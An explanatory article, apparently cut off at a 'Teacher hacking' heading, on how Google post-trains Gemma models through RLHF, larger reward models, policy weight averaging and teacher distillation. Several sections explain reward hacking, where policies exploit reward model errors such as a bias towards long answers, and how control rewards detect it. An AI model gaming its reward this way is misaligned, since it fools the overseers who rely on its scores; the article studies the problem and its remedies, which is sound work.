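# How Google post-trains Gemma: teacher distillation, averaged reward models and averaged policies

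## Reward models, reward hacking and weight averaging: the background

Gemma is a family of language models that Google DeepMind trains and releases for anyone to download. A Gemma model starts out as a text predictor and becomes an assistant through post-training, which covers all the training after the first, general stage. Much of post-training consists of teaching the model to write responses that get a high score from a second neural network, the reward model. The score only approximates quality, and if the model is optimized for it too strongly, the responses get worse while their scores stay high. This failure is known as reward hacking. Some of the remedies that Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed involve averaging the corresponding parameters of several separately trained networks.

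### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training requires only a very large amount of text. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage. But it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, so it is not yet much use as an assistant.

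The standard way to close that gap goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. OpenAI's contractors wrote the examples for this stage, and the dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The second stage trained a reward model on human judgements. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which used about 31,000 prompts without human answers. The model wrote its own responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

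Training a policy in this way to raise a reward model's score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the language model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing responses. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

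### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The difficulty is that nobody has told the labellers, or the network, what the number ought to be. The data record only that one response beat another. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, supplies the link:

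P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a labeller prefers A. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, about 88% if it is higher by 2, and about 95% if it is higher by 3.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap costs 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and an isolated reward of 6 has no meaning. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.)

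The reward model can also lower its loss by using any feature that tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, whether that feature is accuracy or the number of bullet points.

### The objective and its leash

If the policy simply maximised r, nothing would hold it near sensible language. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the anchor, which is normally the SFT model:

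maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ anchor)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the penalty on a single response is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the policy than under the anchor. If training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the anchor, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the response loses about 0.3 reward points.

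The objective has an exact solution, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. The best policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the anchor and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time at β = 10 and 73% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are roughly 22,000 to one. A small β therefore makes the policy follow even slight differences in reward, including mistaken ones. Raising β limits the effect of those mistakes but also discards much of the useful information in the rewards.

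Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that in their experiments it helped no more than stopping training early. True quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only reduced that distance. They add that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

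Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. It samples N responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N optimises more strongly against the reward model, but sampling takes N times as much compute for every answer.

### Reward hacking, and the case of length

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the term now covers several distinct mechanisms, including programs that pass a visible test without solving the problem and agents that tamper with the environment they run in. Here, the term refers to exploiting a learned reward.

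Length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model using WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements on long answers to open questions. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward rose by 0.82. When the researchers compared answers within length bands 20 tokens wide, the gain was only 0.02, so just 2% of the improvement came from anything except longer answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange the share was 53%, though the answers there were already close to the length limit.

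They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. The resulting policy won 56% of comparisons against the SFT model, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The researchers say that the judges, which were simulated annotators built on language models, may themselves favour long answers. Still, the reward model looks weak, since it agreed with the human choice on only 61.5% of held-out comparisons and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

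Longer answers may be more informative, so growth in length does not prove hacking. The WebGPT result is persuasive because little else improved. A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem either. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, the average answer shrank to 120 tokens, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with the standard one. *ODIN* (2024), which calls verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, also reports that a larger β limited length but lowered the win score.

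### Why it gets worse, and how a second judge shows it

Best-of-N is the simplest case that shows why hacking grows with optimisation. Each response's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error. The higher-scoring of two responses is probably a bit better than the other and probably a bit overrated. The highest-scoring of a thousand is likely to be heavily overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

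Pure chance error, however, explains only why quality improves less than the scores do. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which error and quality are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If the two vary equally, half of every apparent gain is error, but the other half is real, so quality never falls. For quality to fall, the responses with the most inflated scores must also be poor ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It reports that the errors of reward models are light-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are very rare, and proves that light-tailed errors independent of quality would not produce overoptimisation. Since overoptimisation happens anyway, the paper suggests that error and quality are probably related.

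Reward hacking is hard to see from the training run itself, because the reward model's score rises throughout, just as it would if the policy were improving. Detecting it requires a control reward, which is a separate and usually larger reward model used only to check whether the policy has improved, not to train it. If both scores rise, the improvement is probably real, but if the training score keeps rising while the control score falls, the policy has begun to exploit the first model's mistakes.

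Gao and colleagues built their experiment around this idea. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. It labelled the comparisons from which smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then learned, and it also judged the policies trained against them. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the judge's score followed

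R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

with a and b fitted to the data. The curve climbs, reaches its peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and then declines. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their peak came later and higher. A larger policy, by contrast, did not overoptimise more than a small one, which surprised the researchers.

A control reward also has limits. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains the preference for a much larger judge as a way to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. But the judge is still a network, and if it shares the training reward model's bias towards long answers, both scores will rise together and the control reward will not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

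### Two sources of error

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a paper from Google DeepMind, trace reward hacking to two weaknesses in how reward models come about.

During reinforcement learning, the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Those responses are a fixed set, typically written by the SFT model or something like it, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Gao and colleagues again use length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. The reward model can then learn to score longer answers higher without limit, because the comparisons include no answers long enough to be tiresome. The policy produces such answers only once it has drifted. Ramé and colleagues add that reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text, which drives the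 policy further in the same direction. Fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses help but require more labelling, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains from each new round.

The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call "quite high" but Ramé and colleagues cite as low. If each question had a right answer and labellers erred independently, that rate would mean about one label in six was wrong. Some of the disagreement comes from fatigue and misunderstanding, and some from differences of opinion. Ramé and colleagues point out that labellers under pressure also rely on easy cues such as length, bullet points and politeness.

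The distinction matters because random errors tend to cancel as data accumulate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of them. The best achievable quality still grew with the amount of data along the same kind of curve, though the curve fit slightly less well.

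In their theory, the achievable gain scales with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore supports only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence before further optimisation stops helping. Their experiments selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, so the numbers may not carry over directly to policy training. More data of the same kind also doesn't correct a bias that labellers share. If most of them prefer longer answers, a larger dataset teaches the reward model that preference more accurately.

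### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

One response to unreliable reward models is to train several and pool them. Pooling partly cancels mistakes that differ from model to model, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the models share.

The obvious way to pool reward models is a prediction ensemble, which keeps the networks separate, runs each response through all of them, and averages the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studied such ensembles, and the idea is as old as RLHF. However, five reward models of 7 billion parameters each take as much memory as one of 35 billion, and every response the policy writes during training needs five passes instead of one. Ramé and colleagues object that this makes it harder to use larger reward models, which is the other known way to get better ones.

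Weight averaging combines the networks before anyone uses them. Given M networks of identical architecture with weights θ₁ to θ_M, it forms

θ_average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

and discards the originals. What remains is one network of the ordinary size that needs one pass per response. The saving applies only to use, since someone still has to train all M networks first.

An averaged network may not perform well. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplication and nonlinear functions, so averaging the weights of several networks does not average their outputs. Even without the nonlinear functions, averaging can fail. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. It returns the input unchanged whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, but averaging those two networks gives two weights of 0, and the result is zero for every input. Real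 networks can encode the same behaviour in vastly more ways, and averaging unrelated networks normally yields one that performs badly. According to Ramé and colleagues, a shared random starting point is not enough to prevent this. Their method relies on networks that all derive from the same pre-trained model.

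## Gemma 2: a larger reward model and averaged policies

The first Gemma models came out in 2024 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind post-trained them in much the same way as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Gemma 2, released later that year, kept the general method, but a larger model now wrote most of the example responses, the reward model had about ten times as many parameters as the policy, and the team averaged the weights of several trained policies. Google has not reported averaging reward models for Gemma 2.

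### The Gemma 1 recipe and its automatic rater

*Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages, SFT and RLHF. For SFT, the team used English-only prompt-response pairs, some from people and some from models. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on human raters' choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They found that both stages mattered for benchmark results and human ratings, but published no scores for a model that skipped either one.

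To choose the SFT data, the researchers used a language model as a judge. They gave the same held-out prompts to a test model and a baseline model, shuffled the two responses, and had a larger, more capable model pick the better one. Separate sets of prompts covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The judge used rubrics and written principles, and reasoned step by step.

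RLHF also used a judge of this kind. Mesnard and colleagues "relied on a high capacity model as an automatic rater" to tune hyperparameters "and additionally mitigate reward hacking", and compared their policies with baseline models. (Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before a training run.) As described, the rater compared policies and did not supply the reward, so it worked much like a control reward. The team could reject a run that scored poorly and change the settings.

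This arrangement makes sense, because a policy trained directly on the rater's verdicts can learn to exploit the rater too. Some risk remains, because choosing the best of many runs by those verdicts still mildly optimises against the rater. Like any control reward, the rater may also share the reward model's bias towards long answers.

Google's *Gemma Model Card* credits "a novel RLHF method" with substantial gains in Gemma 1.1, an update to the original release. Human raters compared the Gemma models with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, on about 1,000 prompts for instruction following and about 400 for safety. With ties counted as half a win, the 7B model's win rate rose from 51.7% in the original release to 61.2% in version 1.1 for instruction following, and from 58% to 63.5% for safety. The 2B model improved by less than four points on each. These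 gains may also reflect any other changes Google made between the two releases.

### A teacher writes the responses

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, again started post-training with SFT on English text. The prompts were both real and synthetic, and this time the responses came mostly from a teacher, a larger model whose outputs the smaller one learns to reproduce.

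The team did not name the teacher or give its size. If the description applies to all three sizes, the 27B model's teacher must have had more than 27 billion parameters. The obvious candidate is a model from Gemini, Google's proprietary family, but that is a guess. Unlike the two smaller models, the 27B model had no teacher during pre-training, so post-training may have been the first time it learned from a larger model.

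The researchers also ran on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token of them.

Google extended the Gemma 1.1 data with prompts from internal and public sources. It took the prompts, but not the answers, from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public dataset of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Google doesn't explain this choice. A likely reason is that the prompts show what people ask, while the answers come from various chatbots, some of them probably worse than the teacher. The answers may also contain a chatbot's own name, which Gemma should not learn to repeat.

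One of the team's filters removes "mistaken self-identification data", and others remove duplicates, certain personal information, and unsafe or toxic model outputs. The team also included examples that encourage a model to attribute claims to the text it is given, to hedge, and to refuse when it would otherwise make something up. According to Riviere and colleagues, these examples improved factuality without lowering other scores. The first *Gemma* report makes the claim in the same words, and neither report gives numbers for it.

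### A reward model ten times the size of the policy

The Gemma 2 team ran RLHF on the same prompts as SFT, with an algorithm "similar" to Gemma 1.1's. The first Gemma report calls that algorithm novel but doesn't explain how it works. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as J-BOND, which trains a policy to imitate the better of two sampled responses. Gemma 2 therefore probably used J-BOND or something close to it, although its report doesn't cite *BOND*. Sessa was a core contributor to Gemma 2, which makes this a little more likely.

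If the inference is right, each RLHF run included some weight averaging, because J-BOND's anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights, a running average in which recent weights count most.

The reward model was new, and Riviere and colleagues describe it as "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". Taken literally, that means a reward model with about 20 billion parameters for the smallest policy and 270 billion for the largest. They don't give the reward model's size or say whether all three policies shared one.

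Such a large reward model slows training less than its size might suggest. It can process a finished response in one pass, whereas the policy has to write the response token by token, which Sessa and colleagues call the main bottleneck in this kind of training. People who download Gemma never run the reward model, so its size doesn't affect them.

The Gemma 2 team gives no reason for the increase and doesn't mention reward hacking in its account of post-training. There are reasons to expect a larger reward model to be harder to exploit, but no published experiment on Gemma 2 tests them. Suppose the policy answers a history question confidently and gets the date wrong. A small reward model that hasn't learned the date can respond only to the confident tone, so RLHF teaches the policy to sound confident. A larger one is more likely to have learned the date in pre-training and can learn to score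 the answer lower. It can also rely less on cues such as length, because it can detect more of what makes an answer good.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support this argument, since overoptimisation set in later with larger reward models. But the reward model's own size seems to have mattered, not its size relative to the policy. When they trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million, the larger policy gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the judge's was also nearly the same. A reward model of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

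If that finding carries over to Gemma 2, its reward model helps because it is large, whether or not it is larger than the policy. That is far from certain, because Gao and colleagues tested no reward model above 3 billion parameters.

A larger reward model is still affected by policy drift and by biases that labellers share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that more training data also reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Google has not disclosed how many comparisons it used for Gemma 2.

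Using such a large reward model also makes it hard to find a good control reward, because few models are much stronger than one with perhaps 270 billion parameters. In Gemma 1, a high-capacity model checked the policies but didn't supply the reward they were trained on. Gemma 2 took its reward from a very large model, so the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Riviere and colleagues don't say whether they also kept the automatic rater from Gemma 1.

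The Gemma 2 paper describes the new reward model as "oriented more towards conversational capabilities, specifically multi-turn". It gives no further details, but Google may have added comparisons of responses from later in a conversation. That would help with the drift problem, because a reward model trained mostly on single exchanges has to score unfamiliar text by the fifth or sixth turn.

### Two descriptions of the averaging

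The *Gemma 2* report describes the averaging in two sentences that don't quite match. In the overview of post-training, the team says it averages "the models obtained after each phase", but in a later paragraph on model merging, it refers to "different models obtained by running our pipeline with different hyperparameters".

Suppose the team tried three sets of hyperparameters. It could have run SFT three times, averaged the results, started three RLHF runs from that average, and then averaged the three resulting policies. This would fit the words "after each phase". Or it could have run the whole pipeline three times and averaged only the final policies, which is the more natural meaning of "running our pipeline".

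RLHF runs that start from the same averaged SFT model have had little time to diverge, while complete runs share only the pre-trained model, so their weights are likely to be further apart. Averaging complete runs could therefore cancel more of their individual mistakes, but it would also be more likely to produce a network that performs badly.

"The models obtained after each phase" could also mean one model from SFT and one from RLHF. Their average would be

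(θ_SFT + θ_RLHF) / 2 = θ_SFT + ½ (θ_RLHF − θ_SFT)

which keeps half of the change that RLHF made to the weights. This would pull the policy back towards its starting point, somewhat as a stronger KL penalty would have done during training. Averaging several RLHF runs has a different purpose, which is to cancel what is peculiar to each run and keep what the runs have in common.

Google may have combined these procedures. The report doesn't specify how many models went into an average, which hyperparameters differed, or whether the models were weighted equally.

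The team appears to have averaged policies rather than reward models. The sentence about hyperparameters cites "Ramé et al., 2024". Ramé was the first author of two Google DeepMind papers on weight averaging that year, but the reference list includes only WARP, which averages policies, and not WARM, which averages reward models. "Our pipeline" also produces policies, and the report mentions only one new reward model. That reward model could still be an average, but nothing in the report suggests that it is.

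The citation also doesn't show that Google followed WARP in full. WARP combines a moving-average anchor, a merge of separately trained policies and a partial return to the initial weights, then repeats the cycle. Only the merge clearly matches the sentence in the report. In a comment on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and discussing papers, one of WARP's authors wrote that the method "allows the training of a Gemma LLM surpassing all previous releases". The author didn't name Gemma 2, so the comment could refer to an experimental model.

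Google averaged policies, not reward models, and this matters for reward hacking. If one RLHF run learns to overuse a phrase that the reward model overrates, averaging that policy with others may dilute the habit. But if every run used the same reward model, every run was exposed to the same errors. A flaw that is easy to find, such as a preference for long answers, would probably affect all the policies and remain in their average.

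### What the evaluations found

Riviere and colleagues had human raters evaluate the finished models, with Gemma 1.1 7B for comparison.

| Model | Followed all instructions | Safety score against GPT-4o | User satisfaction (1–5) | Goal achievement (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.3% | 42.8% | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.5% | 57.5% | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.1% | 57.8% | 4.04 | 4.08 |
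| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7% | 55.0% | 4.20 | 4.24 |

The instruction-following score is the share of held-out, single-turn prompts on which the model followed every instruction. Its margins of error are between 1.8 and 3 points. For safety, raters compared each model's responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a tie counts as half a win. For satisfaction and goal achievement, raters worked through 500 held-out scenarios in conversations that averaged 8.4 user turns. Each scenario set out a series of requests, such as brainstorming or making a plan.

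The 2B model is the best evidence that post-training itself improved. Before post-training, it was clearly weaker than the older 7B model, averaging 48.7 against 57.9 over 17 benchmarks. After post-training, raters rated it higher for conversation, and it followed instructions about equally well. The safety scores also suggest that post-training improved, since they hardly vary with size and all three Gemma 2 models score well above Gemma 1.1. However, pre-training benchmarks don't measure conversational ability, so the 2B comparison is indirect evidence.

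Automated safety tests gave more mixed results. On RealToxicity, where lower is better, the average toxicity score rose from 8.04 for Gemma 1.1 7B to 8.84 for Gemma 2 27B. On Toxigen, another toxicity test, the smallest model's score worsened from 29.6 to 48.3. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, improved from 45.3 for Gemma 1.1 7B to 51.6 for Gemma 2 27B.

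The team also reports ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The 27B model had an Elo rating of 1218, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 1206. A 12-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, so the two were close, but Gemma had less than half as many parameters. The 9B model scored 1187 and the 2B model 1126. Four larger open models ranked above the 27B, including Llama 3.1 70B at 1244. The published ranking doesn't include Gemma 1.1, so we can't tell from it how much Gemma improved. Researchers have since disputed how reliable Arena ratings are.

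Only the comparison between each pre-trained Gemma 2 model and its post-trained version holds pre-training fixed. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | MBPP before | MBPP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.2 | 56.1 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 67.4 |

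Post-training evidently didn't damage these abilities. Riviere and colleagues suspect that the post-trained models are better at understanding formatted questions, so the gains may not reflect more knowledge or skill. The two tests are also a poor check for reward hacking, because they don't penalise a model for becoming long-winded or overconfident in conversation.

None of these results isolates the effect of a single step. Between Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2, Google changed the architecture, the pre-training data, the SFT responses, the reward model and the dialogue format, and introduced model merging. The comparison on MMLU and MBPP removes the differences in pre-training but still measures the combined effect of SFT, distillation, RLHF and averaging. The report's ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time, cover only pre-training, architecture and the formatting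 of test questions.

An ablation of the averaging would have taken fairly little extra work, since the team had to train the separate policies anyway and needed only to evaluate them alongside their average. Testing the larger reward model would have required more RLHF runs with a smaller one, and human raters to judge both sets of policies. The report also contains no reward curves, KL divergences or response lengths, so readers cannot check whether the policies' answers grew longer as their rewards rose.

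## Learning from a larger teacher

Google uses teachers in pre-training as well as in post-training. During pre-training, the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and every Gemma 3 model learned to match a larger model's token probabilities. The distillation experiments in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports all concern pre-training, so the evidence on distillation in post-training comes from other papers.

### The loss, token by token

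When a model learns from ordinary text, each position supplies one correct next token, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to that token. Distillation uses the teacher's whole set of probabilities instead. In *Gemma 2*, the loss at each position is the cross-entropy between teacher and student:

loss = −Σ P_teacher(x | context) × log P_student(x | context)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The cat slept on the".

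| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | −log of student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| bed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| moon | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 |

If the training text continues with "sofa", the ordinary loss is 0.69. The distillation loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20, or about 1.02. The higher number doesn't mean that the student is doing worse, because the teacher divides its probability among several words, and even a student that matched it exactly would have a loss of 0.90. The remaining 0.12 is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's.

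The more important difference is how each loss changes the student. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. Both losses push each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. When "sofa" is the single correct token, the push is +0.5 for "sofa", −0.2 for "bed" and −0.3 for "moon". When the teacher's probabilities are the target, the push is +0.1 for "sofa", +0.1 for "bed" and −0.2 for "moon".

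So training on the single token makes "bed" less likely, although a bed is a good place for a cat to sleep. Over many similar sentences, "bed" would sometimes be the correct token and the updates would average out. Distillation gives the student that average at once, because its loss is the average of the three single-token losses, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The student gets a less noisy signal from each token of text, as long as the teacher's probabilities are good.

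### Sampling 256 logits

Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so using the teacher's full output would mean handling that many numbers for each of the 14 trillion tokens that the largest Gemma 3 model trained on.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the team instead sampled 256 logits per token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. This is about one in a thousand vocabulary entries. They set the target probability of every other entry to zero and rescaled the remaining 256 to sum to one.

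If the sample in the example above contained only "sofa" and "bed", their targets would become 0.67 and 0.33, and the target for "moon" would be zero. These targets are slightly more concentrated than the teacher's original probabilities. The distortion should usually be small, because sampling by probability rarely misses a likely token. It would be larger where thousands of tokens are plausible, such as at the start of a stranger's surname. The report describes the shortcut only for pre-training and doesn't measure how much it harms the student's performance.

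### Google's experiments on distillation in pre-training

In the main experiment in *Gemma 2*, the team trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one by distillation from a 7B teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 over three benchmarks, and the distilled one averaged 67.7. The team chose a 7B teacher to keep the ratio of teacher size to student size close to their target of 27B to 9B.

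They also trained three smaller students and measured their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity, where lower is better, is the exponential of the average loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Student's size | From scratch | Distilled from a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

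Perplexity falls by about 2 at every student size. The same drop is a slightly larger proportional improvement when perplexity is lower, so the benefit doesn't seem to shrink as the student approaches the teacher's size, at least over this range.

Both comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, but not the amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. Running a 7B teacher over the data therefore takes about as much computation as training the 2B student. With that extra computation, a student trained from scratch could have been trained on more text. Google still had a reason to prefer the teacher, because it was already training its small models on more than 50 times the theoretically recommended number of tokens for their size, and additional text helps very little by then.

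The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* notes a common finding that small models learn best from fairly small teachers, and tests it by training the same student model separately with a smaller and a larger teacher. The student with the smaller teacher had lower perplexity after short training, but the one with the larger teacher did better after long training. The team suspects that a worse teacher has a regularising effect, discouraging the student from fitting fine detail, and that earlier studies stopped training before the better teacher's advantage could outweigh this effect.

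It isn't obvious how this applies to post-training, which uses far less text but starts from a model that has already learned a lot. For Gemma 3's post-training, Google used a large instruction-tuned teacher.

### Letting the student write

Distillation on a fixed set of responses has a weakness, however good the teacher is. During training, the student always predicts the next token of text it didn't generate, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

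Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would never have written. It then has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a 100-token response. After that, it is continuing a kind of text that was absent from its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. A student solving a maths problem may make a mistake in the second line and then fail to recover, because the teacher's solutions contained no such mistakes.

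Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, borrowed a remedy from robotics, where a learner acts and an expert then labels the situations in which the learner ended up. Applied to language models, each step of training works like this:

1. The student receives a batch of prompts and writes a response to each.
2. The teacher reads each response and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
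3. The training program measures the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at each position, and averages over the response.
4. The student's weights change so as to reduce that divergence, and the next batch begins.

The student generates the responses and the teacher only evaluates them, which saves money because a large model generates text more slowly than a small one. The student has to be reasonably competent at the start, or its responses will be too incoherent for the teacher's feedback to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with students that had already been through SFT. Their method also allows some batches to contain the student's own responses and others to come from a fixed dataset.

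*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the method with the two standard ones, SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT gives the model feedback on every token, but on text it didn't write. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own text but gives sparse feedback, often a single score for a whole response. On-policy distillation combines the two by giving feedback on every token of the model's own text.

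### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence in the third step can run in either direction, and the result depends on which one the researchers pick:

forward KL = Σ P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

reverse KL = Σ P_student × log(P_student / P_teacher)

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. They differ when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the prompt asks for a primary colour, and the teacher answers "red" or "blue" with probability 49.5% each and "purple", which is wrong, with probability 1%. The student is capable of only two behaviours, a broad one and a narrow one.

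| | Red | Blue | Purple | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Broad student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Forward KL favours the broad student because it heavily penalises giving low probability to anything the teacher often produces, as the narrow student does with "blue". Reverse KL favours the narrow student because it penalises output that the teacher almost never produces, and the broad student produces "purple" a third of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn that forward KL can lead a small student to hallucinate, whereas reverse KL tends to give better responses with less variety. They also tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which lies between the two.

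The best divergence depended on the task. For translation, intermediate divergences beat both forward and reverse KL. Forward KL did well on arithmetic, and reverse KL did much better than forward KL when the student had to follow many kinds of instruction. This last case is the closest to Gemma, which is a general assistant.

A related method from the same year, MiniLLM by Gu and colleagues, also trains on the student's own text, but it minimises reverse KL over whole responses. The loss used by Agarwal and colleagues compares the two models' next-token probabilities and treats the preceding text as fixed. MiniLLM also adjusts the probabilities of earlier tokens according to what they led to, as reinforcement learning would. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their approach is simpler and more stable, because MiniLLM needs several extra techniques to control noise, reward hacking and a bias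 in response length. *Gemma 2* cites both papers for its on-policy distillation but doesn't specify a loss.

### How much it helped

Agarwal and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with the usual methods, which train on fixed text, using T5, an older family of Google language models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did at summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much at translating English into German, and 1.9 times as much at school arithmetic.

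The method also needed less data. For summarisation, a student trained this way on 5% of the articles, without any reference summaries, did better than one trained by ordinary distillation on all the articles with their summaries. In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy generally rose as the share of student-written solutions increased above a quarter.

The gains were much smaller for general instruction following. The researchers report improvements of 2 percentage points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 1 point on MMLU, where the student began almost 17 points behind the teacher. These results are the most relevant to Gemma, although T5 models are smaller and older than Gemma and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than conversation.

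Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with reinforcement learning in a single objective:

maximise: (1 − α) × expected reward − α × divergence from the teacher

This resembles the RLHF objective, with the teacher as the anchor in place of the SFT model. The student can therefore improve by moving towards its anchor, which an ordinary RLHF policy cannot do. In the experiment, the reward came from a model that checks whether a summary follows from the article. The students wrote more factually consistent summaries than the teacher, which was 12 times their size. They also scored higher on overlap with human summaries than students whose anchor was their own starting point. Google describes on-policy distillation as part of Gemma 2's SFT stage, so it apparently didn't combine distillation with RL in this way.

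### Teacher hacking

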